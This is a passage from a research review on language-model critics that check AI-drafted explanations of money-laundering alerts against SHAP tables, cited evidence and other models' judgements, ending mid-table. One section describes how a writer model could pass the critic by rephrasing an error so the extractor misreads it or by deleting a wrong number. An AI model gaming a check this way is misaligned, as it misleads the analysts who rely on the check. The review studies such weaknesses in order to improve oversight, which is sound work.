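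Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, puts more weight on this danger, arguing that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust a machine's output. This is also an opinion piece, but the trial by Naik and colleagues supports it, since their investigators had to find conversations and payments that the models had made up. Comparing a sample of filed reports with the banks' records, without telling reviewers which reports a model had drafted, would show whether accuracy has improved.

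## A critic that compares each claim with the source table

A critic can check a triage narrative more easily than a suspicious activity report. A report might mention a phone call that the bank never made, and no file would show that the call didn't happen. For a triage narrative, the SHAP table gives the correct value, sign and rank of every feature the narrative is supposed to explain. A language model can turn the narrative back into a table, and a program can then find where it differs from the SHAP table.

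A system by He and Martens compares each claim in a narrative with the source table and returns the errors to the model that wrote it, which then revises the text. In the best result with a single extractor, faulty narratives fell from 30 to 3 out of 100. But the critic that guided the revisions also counted the faulty narratives, so the result depends on how many errors it overlooks.

### Grading and extracting

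The most direct critic is a language model that receives the narrative and the SHAP table and grades the narrative. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) paired a "narrator" with a "grader", both running on GPT-4o. To test the grader, they wrote 50 narratives: 8 with a wrong value, 8 with a wrong direction and 34 without errors. The grader passed one of the 16 faulty narratives and rejected one of the 34 correct ones.

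The critic would probably do worse on new texts, because the researchers adjusted its instructions on these same 50 narratives until it agreed with them at least 95 percent of the time. With earlier instructions, it regularly missed a wrong direction when the values were correct.

The grader also raised false alarms. In one case, the SHAP table showed that a mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills both made it more likely to be poisonous. The narrative reported this correctly, but the grader marked it as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about poisonous mushrooms. It may also have relied on its own expectations instead of the table, as models that write narratives do, since a lack of odour counted as a sign of safety for other mushrooms in the data. The grader also failed every narrative in a set about malware in PDF files for accuracy, apparently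 because it couldn't verify words like "larger" without knowing the typical file size.

Zytek and colleagues suggest using the grader as a safeguard, so that the user sees the ordinary SHAP chart in place of any narrative that fails. At OCBC, an analyst would lose some time if the grader rejected a correct narrative, but any error it missed would still reach the analyst as fluent text.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a program for the comparison. Their extractor, also GPT-4o, never receives the SHAP table, so it cannot copy the correct answers from it.

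The researchers tested this method in two ways. First, they shuffled the SHAP values among the features in 60 tables and had GPT-4o write narratives from them. When they compared the extracted claims with the original tables, they found errors in rank or sign in all 60 narratives. Second, they ran the critic on 60 narratives that members of their team had written from correct tables. It reported errors in eight, seven of which contained mistakes or ambiguous wording. The researchers assumed that the other 52 were correct, which gave one false alarm among 53 correct narratives.

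### Write, check and revise

The earlier method only scored narratives. He and Martens use the scores to improve them:

1. **Write:** a language model, the writer, receives the four features with the largest SHAP values and explains them in at most ten sentences.
2. **Extract:** the extractor receives the narrative without the SHAP table. For each feature, it returns a rank from 0 (most important) to 3, a sign of +1 or −1, and a value if the narrative gives an exact number.
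3. **Compare:** a program checks these entries against the SHAP table.
4. **Report:** the program lists the features with errors and says whether each error concerns rank, sign or value.
5. **Revise:** the writer receives its original instructions again, including the SHAP table, along with its last draft and the list of errors. It must leave the rest of the text unchanged.
6. **Stop:** the process ends when the program finds no errors, or after two revisions.

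In an example about a student's chances of passing, the program reports all three kinds of error in the narrative. It reports a value error because the narrative gives 5 for how often the student goes out, while the table has 4. It reports a sign error because the narrative presents weekend drinking as an advantage, although drinking lowered the predicted chance of passing. It also reports rank errors for going out and past failures, because the narrative swaps their order of importance.

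This list reveals the correction for a wrong sign, since there are only two possible signs, but to correct the 5, the writer has to look up the value in the SHAP table. In other versions of the system, the program also supplies the corrections, which are to change 5 to 4, reverse the effect of drinking, and move the sentences about going out and failures.

### Five versions and five models

He and Martens tested the system on 100 cases, 20 from each of five datasets about students, football matches, German loans, diabetes and strokes. An older model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, wrote four full sets of first drafts, and they used the set with the worst scores throughout to leave more room for improvement. A bank using a better model to write its first drafts would start with fewer errors, so it shouldn't expect to remove as many.

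The paper compares five versions of the system. One only names the errors. Two also give corrections, one in the program's fixed wording and the other in a summary by a language model. The last two add an editor, another language model that suggests ways to make the text more coherent.

Five language models took turns filling all the roles in each version. The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still had reported errors at the end. The numbers in brackets come from a second experiment, in which all five models extracted the claims and the majority decided.

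| Model | Errors named | Corrections, summarised | Corrections, fixed wording | Summarised, plus editor | Fixed wording, plus editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 (1) | 9 (6) | 8 (6) | 28 (23) | 25 (20) |
| GPT-5 | 6 (4) | 9 (7) | 10 (8) | 25 (17) | 24 (14) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 (15) | 5 (9) | 7 (7) | 21 (23) | 24 (32) |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 (7) | 8 (3) | 5 (8) | 47 (40) | 41 (39) |
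| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 (15) | 13 (7) | 12 (8) | 28 (26) | 35 (27) |

Claude did best when it received only the locations of the errors. The number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after the second. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8 to 100 percent and rank accuracy from 90.5 to 99 percent.

Claude did worse with more guidance partly because the corrections for rank errors were too narrow. In one narrative, the features appeared in the right order, but the phrase "most critically" introduced the least important one. The extractor reasonably moved that feature up to second place. The program then prompted Claude to reorder sentences that were already in order and to change nothing else, so Claude left the text as it was.

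The other reason is false alarms. In a narrative about a football match, one feature "slightly" improved a team's odds and the next gave a "minor" boost, so the extractor couldn't rank them. When Claude was told only that there was a rank error, it added phrases such as "second most impactful", which made the order clear. When it was told to move sentences, it left the vague words in. After reading the narratives with reported errors, He and Martens concluded that Claude had done about equally well in all three versions without an editor.

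DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama did benefit from corrections. When DeepSeek received only the locations of the errors, 14 narratives remained faulty, and He and Martens attribute 10 of these to the lack of clear instructions. When it received summarised corrections, 5 remained faulty. A bank that hosts a smaller model should therefore probably give it the corrections, since the program can produce them without a language model and with very little computation.

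When He and Martens allowed up to nine revisions, accuracy levelled off after the second for most models, although Llama improved for longer. The models had more difficulty when each narrative covered eight features instead of four, with final rank accuracy ranging from 80 percent for Llama to 97 percent for DeepSeek. OCBC gives its model ten features, so it could also get ranks wrong, although its narratives don't have to mention every feature in order.

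Some of the improvement might have occurred without the list of errors, because Claude was rewriting a weaker model's text with access to the correct table and might have fixed some mistakes if simply asked to check the draft again. He and Martens report no comparison with a general check like this, but Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, do for a different task, explaining how trained programs play a computer game. They measured how many predictions based on an explanation came true. The figure was 17 percent with no check, 18 percent after general reflection on the draft, and 46 percent after testing the individual claims on the game-playing program. This suggests that specific feedback accounts for most of the improvement, though an error in copying a table is probably easier to notice on a second reading than a wrong theory about a game.

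### A vote among extractors

The extractors often extracted different information from the same text. Measured rank accuracy for the 100 first drafts ranged from 84.7 to 92.2 percent, depending on the extractor model and the run. Rank accuracy measured with Llama varied by almost three percentage points between runs, even with its randomness setting at zero, while the figure measured with Claude was the same every time.

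He and Martens therefore had all five models read each narrative and took the majority's answer for every rank, sign and value. The number of reported faults fell in 19 of the 25 combinations of model and version, stayed the same in one and rose in five. When Claude wrote the narratives and the feedback only named the errors, the only remaining fault was a wrong value for an applicant's savings. The system had flagged the value as wrong but had not given Claude the correct one.

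Four of the five increases were for DeepSeek, probably because it was the best extractor and the other models outvoted it. With Claude as the writer, the vote produced 18 false alarms across the five versions. At least one model had read the text correctly in 14 of them, including DeepSeek in 13. All five models were wrong in the other four, because a vague sentence can mislead several models at once. He and Martens suggest dropping unreliable voters or running DeepSeek several times instead.

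Voting is cheap but raises a privacy problem. When Claude wrote the narratives, voting increased the average cost of each from about 2 to 6 euro cents, so narratives for OCBC's 302 monthly alerts would cost less than €20. But each voting model receives the full narrative, and two of the five run only on other companies' computers. A bank that keeps its data in-house would have to choose voters from models it can host.

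### Editing for coherence

The versions with an editor did much worse. Claude ended with 28 or 25 faulty narratives, hardly better than the 30 it started with, and Mistral ended with more than 40. These versions revised every narrative twice, including those that were correct from the start.

The editor doesn't receive the SHAP table, and some of its suggestions contradict the table. For a loan applicant, it proposed moving an unfavourable feature behind all the favourable ones to group similar points. This reads better but puts the features in the wrong order of importance. Most of the errors it introduced were ordering errors like this one. With Claude and summarised corrections, rank accuracy fell from 90.5 to 86 percent, while sign accuracy rose from 95.8 to 98 percent.

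An analyst might prefer a narrative that groups the reasons for and against suspicion, and wouldn't be misled as long as it also made clear which reason mattered most. The editor also found problems, such as a "most influential" feature that had only "slightly" raised a student's chances. A bank that wants smoother prose could edit first and compare the text with the table last, so that no later edit introduces an unchecked error.

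### Errors that the extractor misses

The system stops revising a narrative once the extractor finds no errors, and the same extractor provides the final count, so any error it misses stays in the text uncounted. Suppose 36 of the first drafts were faulty and the extractor missed 6 of them. Even if revision corrected 27 of the other 30 and added no new errors, the reported number of faulty narratives would fall by 90 percent, from 30 to 3, while the actual number would fall by 75 percent, from 36 to 9.

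He and Martens leave missed errors out of their analysis. They argue that the narratives without reported errors are too numerous to check by hand, and that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found no missed errors in their 60 shuffled cases. That test was easy, because shuffling a table usually creates several errors and the critic needed to find only one. If each narrative contained three errors and the extractor had an independent 20 percent chance of overlooking each one, it would miss all three in only 0.8 percent of narratives. It would then have a 62 percent chance of finding at least one error in all 60 narratives. But if a revised narrative had only one error left, the same extractor would miss it 20 percent of the time.

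The test also didn't include wrong values, and its extractor was GPT-4o, which is not among the five models He and Martens used. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call for more thorough experiments.

Other critics miss far more errors. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model to write and another to check, but the critic judges the text directly, without an extractor. The researchers labelled the explanations by hand, so they could count missed errors. Of 209 faulty explanations by one writing model, the best critic passed 27 according to the paper's results table, or 45 according to its text. The worst passed 200. Extraction may well be more reliable than direct judgement, but a bank would have to measure this for its own model.

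It would have been manageable to check a sample of the narratives with no reported errors by hand. Claude's best result with one extractor included only 97 of them, and Van den Bulck and colleagues later checked 100 extractions by hand. Van den Bulck and Martens did read narratives that still had reported errors. After the experiment with up to nine revisions, they judged that 23 of the remaining 27 had been flagged by mistake. Because they looked for the critic's mistakes only among the narratives it rejected, their checks could only make the system look better.

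Repeated revision may also favour errors that the extractor can't detect, because the process stops whether the writer corrects an error or rephrases it so that the extractor misreads it. An even simpler way to pass is to remove a wrong number, because the program counts a missing value as correct. The writer could replace a wrong number of senders with "many senders", leaving the analyst with less to check. He and Martens don't report how often this happened. A bank could find out by having people, or at least an extractor not used in the revisions, check the final texts.

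### Claims outside the three fields

Even a perfect extractor would miss some false statements, because the program compares only the rank, sign and value of each feature. Suppose the narrative about the invented customer now gets all of these right but includes this sentence:

> The customer opened a new account 12 days ago to keep the criminal payments separate from their salary.

The sentence passes the critic's check because the account's age, sign and rank are correct, even though the bank has no evidence of the motive. An analyst could easily find the claim about motive more persuasive than any of the numbers.

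The editor made one such claim worse. Perfect attendance had lowered a student's predicted chance of passing, and the narrative suggested that it "may signal other unmeasured factors". To make this clearer, the editor proposed stating outright that the model "associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". A SHAP table can't support either version, because it covers only the features that the classifier uses, but readers could tell that the first was a guess.

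The extractor already collects claims like these in a fourth entry, a one-sentence summary of any assumption the narrative makes about a feature, but the program doesn't check it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had tried to judge assumptions by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. When they altered 47 assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But it didn't rise consistently when models wrote narratives from false tables, perhaps because the models made even bad reasons sound natural. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tried the measure again in a pilot experiment, without useful results.

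A bank could reject every assumption instead of judging whether each one is plausible. OCBC's policy already forbids speculation, and the extractor is supposed to enter "None" when a narrative gives no reason for a feature's effect. If there is any other entry, the program could return the narrative to the writer and ask it to delete the reason. This would probably keep the sentence about the criminal payments from reaching the analyst. It would also remove some sensible explanations, and it could miss claims that aren't about a listed feature.

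## Checking citations and changing the facts

A critic can't use a SHAP table to check a sentence about a customer's motives, so a critic that relies on the table has to ignore or delete such sentences. Torres and colleagues give their critic more information. In their system for triaging money laundering alerts, the language model must cite labelled evidence for its claims. The system then changes or removes some of that evidence to test whether the recommendation depended on it.

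### A file of labelled evidence

For each alert, a program collects a small bundle of evidence, including bank policies and notes on similar cases, and labels every item. For the invented customer, part of the bundle might look like this:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A1 | Alert: score of 0.62, mainly because of the inflows and the 41 senders |
| T1 | Payments in, 2–8 March: $14,850 from 41 senders, six times the usual level |
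| T2 | Payments out, 2–8 March: none |
| C1 | Profile: customer for nine years, newest account opened 12 days ago |
| P1 | Policy: escalate if more than 20 people pay in within a week and most of the money leaves within two days |

The model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert and says how confident it is. It explains the recommendation briefly, with at least one citation in every paragraph, and lists contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. It might write:

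> I recommend escalating this alert because the customer received $14,850 from 41 senders in one week (T1), which meets the bank's criterion for escalation (P1). The newest account is 12 days old (C1). The evidence against escalating is that the customer has been with the bank for nine years (C1). The reason for the payments is missing.

The last two entries improve on OCBC's printed prompt, in which the model is asked only for red flags. They keep the point in the customer's favour and add an instruction for the analyst to find out why 41 people sent money, which might reveal the wedding.

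A critic, which Torres and colleagues call the verifier, then checks that every cited label exists and that amounts, dates and comparisons with limits match the evidence. If the model had cited T7, which doesn't exist, or given the total as $18,450, the verifier would have reported the error and the model would have rewritten the explanation.

### Two tests of the stated reasons

Torres and colleagues call citations "decorative" if the recommendation didn't depend on them, and they use two counterfactual checks to find such citations.

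One way to check an explanation is to change the facts it cites until the decision changes. The language model proposes small edits to those facts, and fixed rules exclude impossible ones, such as negative amounts. A separate validator, which can be a set of rules or a simple scoring model, then tests whether each edit changes the decision. Suppose the language model changes the number of people who sent the $14,850 from 41 to 3. If the validator works like the invented bank's classifier, the score might fall from 0.62 to 0.18, below the threshold of 0.5. The language model is then given the altered file and writes a new explanation, which has to fit the new facts and so can no longer cite a large number of senders.

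This flip would show that the number of senders matters, but not that it was the main reason. If the newest account had been old, the score would also have fallen below the threshold, to about 0.40.

A bigger problem is that the flip happens in the validator, not in the language model. Suppose the language model had escalated the case because the senders had foreign names. The validator's score would still fall when the number of senders dropped to 3, and the language model could easily write an explanation that fits the altered file. This would pass the check as Torres and colleagues describe it, because the language model's own recommendation doesn't have to change. A bank could close this gap by requiring that recommendation to change too.

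The size of the edits matters too. When Mayne and colleagues asked models for any change that would reverse their own decisions, the changes nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 had to change the description of a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46 percent of cases it chose the largest house in the data, with four floors and 10,000 square feet. Similarly, removing the 41 senders, the surge and the new account together would reverse almost any decision to escalate, without showing the analyst which fact mattered. Torres and colleagues therefore limit the size of the edits, but small edits often fail. On income data, only 36 percent of them worked, compared with 97 percent of unrestricted edits.

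The other check removes a cited item or replaces it with another. Without T1, the model should stop citing T1, list the payments as missing evidence and perhaps recommend monitoring the customer instead of escalating. If it still escalates for the same reason, its decision probably didn't depend on T1. This check is the more informative of the two because it tests the language model itself.

### Three versions compared

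Torres and colleagues compared a model that received only a summary of the alert and the transactions, a model that also received the retrieved evidence, and the full system with counterfactual checks.

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | With counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity: cited items that exist | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support: sentences whose cited items contain the names and numbers mentioned | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
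| Faithfulness after removal of a cited item | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Alerts for which the system found a valid flip | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Numerical inconsistency: wrong amounts, limits or dates | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Claims about policy that the policies don't contain | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Retrieval accounts for nearly all the improvement in citation validity, and the counterfactual checks account for about half the improvement in faithfulness after removal. In the full system, about one sentence in eight was still not supported by the items it cited. Almost half of the escalated alerts were not suspicious, regardless of how good their citations were.

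Some of these figures measure properties that the verifier already enforces. It rejects labels that don't exist, so citation validity should be close to 1 by design. The 2 percent of citations that were still invalid are more surprising, because a program can check without error whether a label exists. The system apparently released some explanations that had failed the check. The verifier also enforces correct amounts and part of the removal test, since a model that still cites a removed item is citing a label that no longer exists.

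*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) openly reports a similar effect. Its program deletes a hint from a question if the model's explanation doesn't mention it. Every hint that still influences an answer therefore appears in the explanation, so the score for mentioning such hints is 1 "by construction".

The comparison with the model alone is also hard to interpret. According to the description of the set-up, every version that used a language model went through the verifier, yet 38 percent of the citations from the model alone were invalid, which the verifier should have prevented. If the model alone skipped the verifier, some of the improvement attributed to retrieval in the table came from the verifier. It is also unclear what the model alone could have cited, since it received no bundle.

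It is also unclear how the counterfactual checks improved the explanations. Errors that the verifier finds go back to the language model for repair, but Torres and colleagues describe no such step for explanations that fail a counterfactual check. They may have built one, but the section they cite for details of the test isn't in their paper.

They write that they used one large and one smaller language model, but name neither and publish only one set of results. A bank can't tell whether a model it could host would do as well.

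The main dataset contains 20,000 artificial alerts, which a program generated after learning patterns from the records of a bank, Spar Nord. Torres and colleagues changed its "suspicious" labels to "escalate" and its normal ones to "dismiss", and could assign unclear cases to "monitor" using a range of scores or a fixed limit. No analyst had made these three-way decisions. The policy documents were short texts written for the experiment, and a program generated the case notes from features of the transactions. Real case files contain outdated policies and contradictory notes, so models would probably make more mistakes with them.

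It is still very plausible that labelled evidence and a simple lookup prevent most invented citations, because the lookup is highly reliable. The exact size of the other improvements is much less certain.

### Real citations that support nothing

The explanation of the invented alert wrongly states that the payments meet the criterion in P1, and the verifier would probably miss the error. P1 exists and 41 is more than 20, but the policy also requires that most of the money leave within two days, and T2 shows that none did. The sentence would also count as supported in the table above, because the cited items contain its names and numbers.

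*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports many errors of this kind in a system that monitors Bitcoin transactions. A language model judges each case and cites regulations, and a program removes any citation it can't match to the retrieved text. In 160 assessments, all 202 remaining citations were genuine.

The researchers then tested whether the content of the clauses affected the model's answers. They wrote cases about 14 types of money laundering and replaced the relevant clauses with clauses about a different type. With the wrong clauses, the system's usual model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 90 percent of the cases that broke the rules, down from 100 percent with the right ones. Flagging these cases could be reasonable, since the facts were as suspicious as before. But in 50 of its 123 flags, the model quoted an inapplicable clause as the basis. A much larger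 Llama model did so in 103 of 138 flags, and all of these quotes passed the program's check.

A bank could ask another language model whether the cited text supports the sentence, but models are unreliable in difficult cases. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, models detected the error 93 to 100 percent of the time. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they detected only 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions, because they tended to accept any page on the right topic. Some of the wrong pages may have supported the claim by chance, since legal analysts disagreed with 12 to 16 percent of the test's labels. The misuse of P1 is similar to a wrong-page error, because the policy is about the right subject and only one of its conditions is unmet.

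Stricter models also raised more false alarms. GPT-4o caught 61 percent of the wrong pages but rejected 35 percent of the correct citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 percent and rejected 4 percent. When explicitly told to check the cited page, models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

The problem also occurs outside law. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined language models' answers to open questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the papers the answers cited existed, but two language models that checked them judged that 11 to 16 percent didn't support the claims they were cited for at all.

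### What removal can miss

A cited source can support a sentence even if the model didn't use it to produce that sentence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studied the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B as it answered simple factual questions. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites a study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57 percent of citations did not reflect the model's use of the source. Analysts can't tell whether the model used a source by reading the citation and the source, so removing the source is a sensible test, but it has several weaknesses.

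One problem with removing evidence is that the same information may appear elsewhere. If a bank removes T1, the language model can still learn about the 41 senders from A1 and will probably make the same recommendation, even if the senders were its main reason. To test whether the senders mattered, the bank would have to remove A1 and T1 together. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) compared removal with a method that predicts relevant passages from a model's internal attention values. The two were about equally good at finding relevant evidence when a single passage could change the answer. Removal did worse when several passages contained the same evidence or when the model could answer without the text.

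Removing an item also shortens the file and changes its format, which could affect the recommendation whatever the item contained. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) therefore adds a placebo test that replaces the evidence with evidence from another case. For the invented alert, a bank could replace T1 with an equally long list of another customer's ordinary payments. Torres and colleagues allow substitutions like this but don't report separate results for them.

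A language model's answers vary even when the input is the same, so a bank should also submit the unchanged file several times to see how often the recommendation changes. Torres and colleagues planned a related test, in which they would reorder equivalent transactions and expect the same decision, but their results table doesn't include it.

Removing a fact may also leave traces of it in the remaining evidence. In the Bitcoin system, one agent gathered the evidence and another model judged it. Chaughule and colleagues withheld the risk score from the second model, but the first agent had the score while gathering the evidence. A program could still distinguish high-scoring transactions from low-scoring ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.80, using features of the evidence such as the number of lookups and errors. To test the score's influence in A1, a bank would therefore have to collect the whole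 bundle again without the score.

The audit also found that the judge had little influence on most flags. A fixed rule flagged any transaction linked to a wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90, and this rule accounted for about 94 percent of the system's tendency to flag cases. Removing a cited regulation could change the judge's explanation without affecting a flag set by this rule. Before a bank tests an explanation, it should check that the model that wrote it also made the decision.

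The removal test can also require too many model runs. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) tested citations on 7,405 questions with ten documents each, but left out the removal test because it would have required 11 runs per question. They report one worked example, in which a cited document had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. Their method exaggerates this contrast because it normally counts about half of the ten documents as influential, while the model may cite only two, so some influential documents will almost always be uncited. For a bank with a few hundred alerts a month, 11 runs per alert would be practical.

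### A SHAP threshold for every statement

In *SCAFDS*, Uddin (2026) proposes a different constraint for suspicious activity reports drafted by GPT-4o. The reports are part of a system designed to detect fraud that spreads between banks. A report may include a statement about a suspicious transaction only if a SHAP value above a set threshold supports it. Statements about links between banks and about timing have their own thresholds.

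If a bank applied this to the invented customer with a threshold of 1.0, the draft could mention the inflows (+1.8) and the 41 senders (+1.2), but not the new account (+0.9) or the nine-year relationship (−0.4). Investigators might well want to know about both, because a fact can be important to an investigation even if it had little effect on the classifier's score.

The threshold also limits only which subjects an explanation can mention, not what it says about them. The value of +1.2 would permit a statement that the customer received money from 41 senders, but also one that said 41 fraud victims or 14 senders. To catch the last two, a critic would have to compare the sentence with the customer's record. If the threshold ignored plus and minus signs, an explanation could even cite a long relationship as a ground for suspicion when its value was large and negative.

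Uddin tested the design, but the main result is little evidence of whether it works. Uddin reports that 60 percent of statements were traceable to a number above the threshold, which is the average of 30 percent for transactions, 50 percent for links between banks and 100 percent for timing. The 30 percent was guaranteed because Uddin set the threshold so that the top 30 percent of SHAP values would exceed it. Uddin acknowledges that the 100 percent was also almost guaranteed. If the system had suppressed unsupported statements as intended, all the remaining statements should have been traceable.

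Uddin gives no measured result for a model that drafts reports without thresholds, only the words "approximately substantially lower". Uddin reports that the system beat the next-best network model at detecting fraud by 15.9 percentage points on the main measure, in a test on an artificial network of banks. When Uddin replaced the artificial fraud labels with real enforcement actions against banks, the lead over the same model shrank to 0.7 points.

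The accuracy of the drafts is more informative. Only 58 percent of the amounts, bank identifiers and dates that the researcher checked matched the artificial source data, and 59 percent of the drafts contained all five required kinds of information. The thresholds were apparently part of GPT-4o's prompt, and Naik and colleagues had already found that models can ignore an instruction not to add facts. A program that compared each amount and date with the source data, as Torres and colleagues' verifier does, could have caught many of these errors without using SHAP values.

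## How often a second model catches an error

A bank may want a language model as the critic for sentences that a program can't check, such as one about a customer's motive. It would then need to know what share of faulty narratives the critic catches and what share of correct ones it rejects. Naik and colleagues published neither rate for their judge, and He and Martens did not look for errors that their extractor missed. The best estimates come from other kinds of text.

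### Errors in summaries and financial documents

For *FaithBench*, an early test, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked 11 people, most of them specialists, to mark unsupported statements in several hundred summaries by language models. They then tested 12 critics on the same summaries. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries a critic flags and the share of correct ones it passes. The researchers had picked summaries on which popular critics disagreed, so critics should do better on ordinary ones. The people also found the task hard, and before they discussed their labels, some of them agreed with each other no more often than they would have by chance.

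*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 973 Chinese financial documents, such as research reports, contracts and prospectuses. GPT-4o planted errors in them, and 4,123 remained after five experts vetted the results. In one example, the text gives growth as 10.9 percent, while a table further down shows 5.7 percent. A critic model had to find the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

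| Type of error | GPT-4o: errors caught | GPT-4o: reports that were right | People: errors caught | People: reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as impossible dates | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge, such as misused terms | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Reasoning, such as contradictions | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o caught more errors than the people did, but most of its reports were false alarms. For example, it flagged the year in "first-quarter report for 2025" as an impossible date. An analyst would have to read three or four of its reports to find one real reasoning error. The people rarely raised a false alarm but missed more than half of the harder errors.

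The scoring was strict, because a critic that found the right sentence but named the wrong type of error got no credit. But GPT-4o may have had an advantage with errors it had planted itself. The tests also date from May 2025, and newer models probably do better. When Qwen3-14B, a small open model, reasoned before answering, its reports of reasoning errors were right 41 percent of the time, up from 16 percent, but it still caught only 23 percent of the reasoning errors.

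In a newer test, described in *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) had a model write nine kinds of wrong answers to questions about US company filings. An automatic check confirmed that 3,654 were wrong, while 431 were correct by accident. A language model then judged all of them. It missed 5 percent of the invented regulatory claims, 7 percent of the wrong numbers and 11 percent of the wrong dates, but 26 percent of the unsupported inferences and 38 percent of the reasoning errors.

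Overall, the critic missed about 22 percent of the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues don't report false alarms, but the critic's overall accuracy of 80.2 percent implies only about 13 among the 431 correct answers, or 3 percent. These figures are approximate, because another table in the paper gives different rates for several kinds of error. In both tables, the critic missed 7 percent of wrong numbers. In the second, it missed 32 percent of reasoning errors.

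For most kinds of error, the critic was more likely to miss the error when the answer was further from the correct one. Chen and colleagues also built an improved critic that was 96 percent accurate, but its instructions included the correct answer, which a bank would not have for its narratives.

### Mistakes that models share

Suppose a language model writes that the invented customer's nine years with the bank are a warning sign, because criminals value established accounts. A critic model that makes the same assumption may accept this claim. Using a critic from another provider may not prevent this, because models from different providers often make the same mistakes.

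*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent.

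Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to checking a narrative. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair of texts, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate:

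n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of k models is worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between the models' errors. If the errors were unrelated, r would be 0 and nine models would be worth nine votes. Kohli measured an r of 0.391, so the panel of nine was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on. But a bank that asks several models to check a narrative should not treat a unanimous verdict as proof.

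Choosing a second model from another family may not reduce the overlap in errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several open models the same evidence on 300 public claims. The larger of two Qwen models and a Gemma model of similar size were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen models were both wrong on 88 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 65. In a system where one model proposes evidence and another audits it, using Gemma instead of the larger Qwen model as the auditor did not make the accepted verdicts more reliable.

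### Whether critics favour their own text

A critic might also score its own writing higher than it deserves. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from people and nine models on more than 5,000 answers and summaries. Among texts that people had rated equally, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own and to those of related models. Not every model did this, and Llama 3 8B gave its own texts lower scores.

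Much of the apparent favouritism may come from uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, examined cases where a model preferred its own bad answer to a better one. When they replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model, it often preferred that one too. On average, this accounted for about 90 percent of the favouritism that earlier experiments had measured, though some models still favoured their own answers.

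In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), gpt-oss-120b, which writes OCBC's narratives, scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' average. It might therefore judge its own narratives fairly, but it could still repeat any false assumptions about money mules that it made when writing them.

### What another provider's critic adds

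Several studies nonetheless find that a different model helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Answers improved most when a model from another family checked them, and least when the same model did. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept a wrong answer if they or a related model had written it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on all seven benchmarks, agreement among different models identified correct answers better than a single model judging its own. These tasks have definite answers that a second model can work out for itself, but it cannot do the same for a customer's motive.

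Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the review of longer texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and talks and planted five errors in each. Models then reviewed them without seeing the original instructions. Song counted how many of the 150 errors each pair of reviews found:

| Reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in separate sessions | 64 (43%) |
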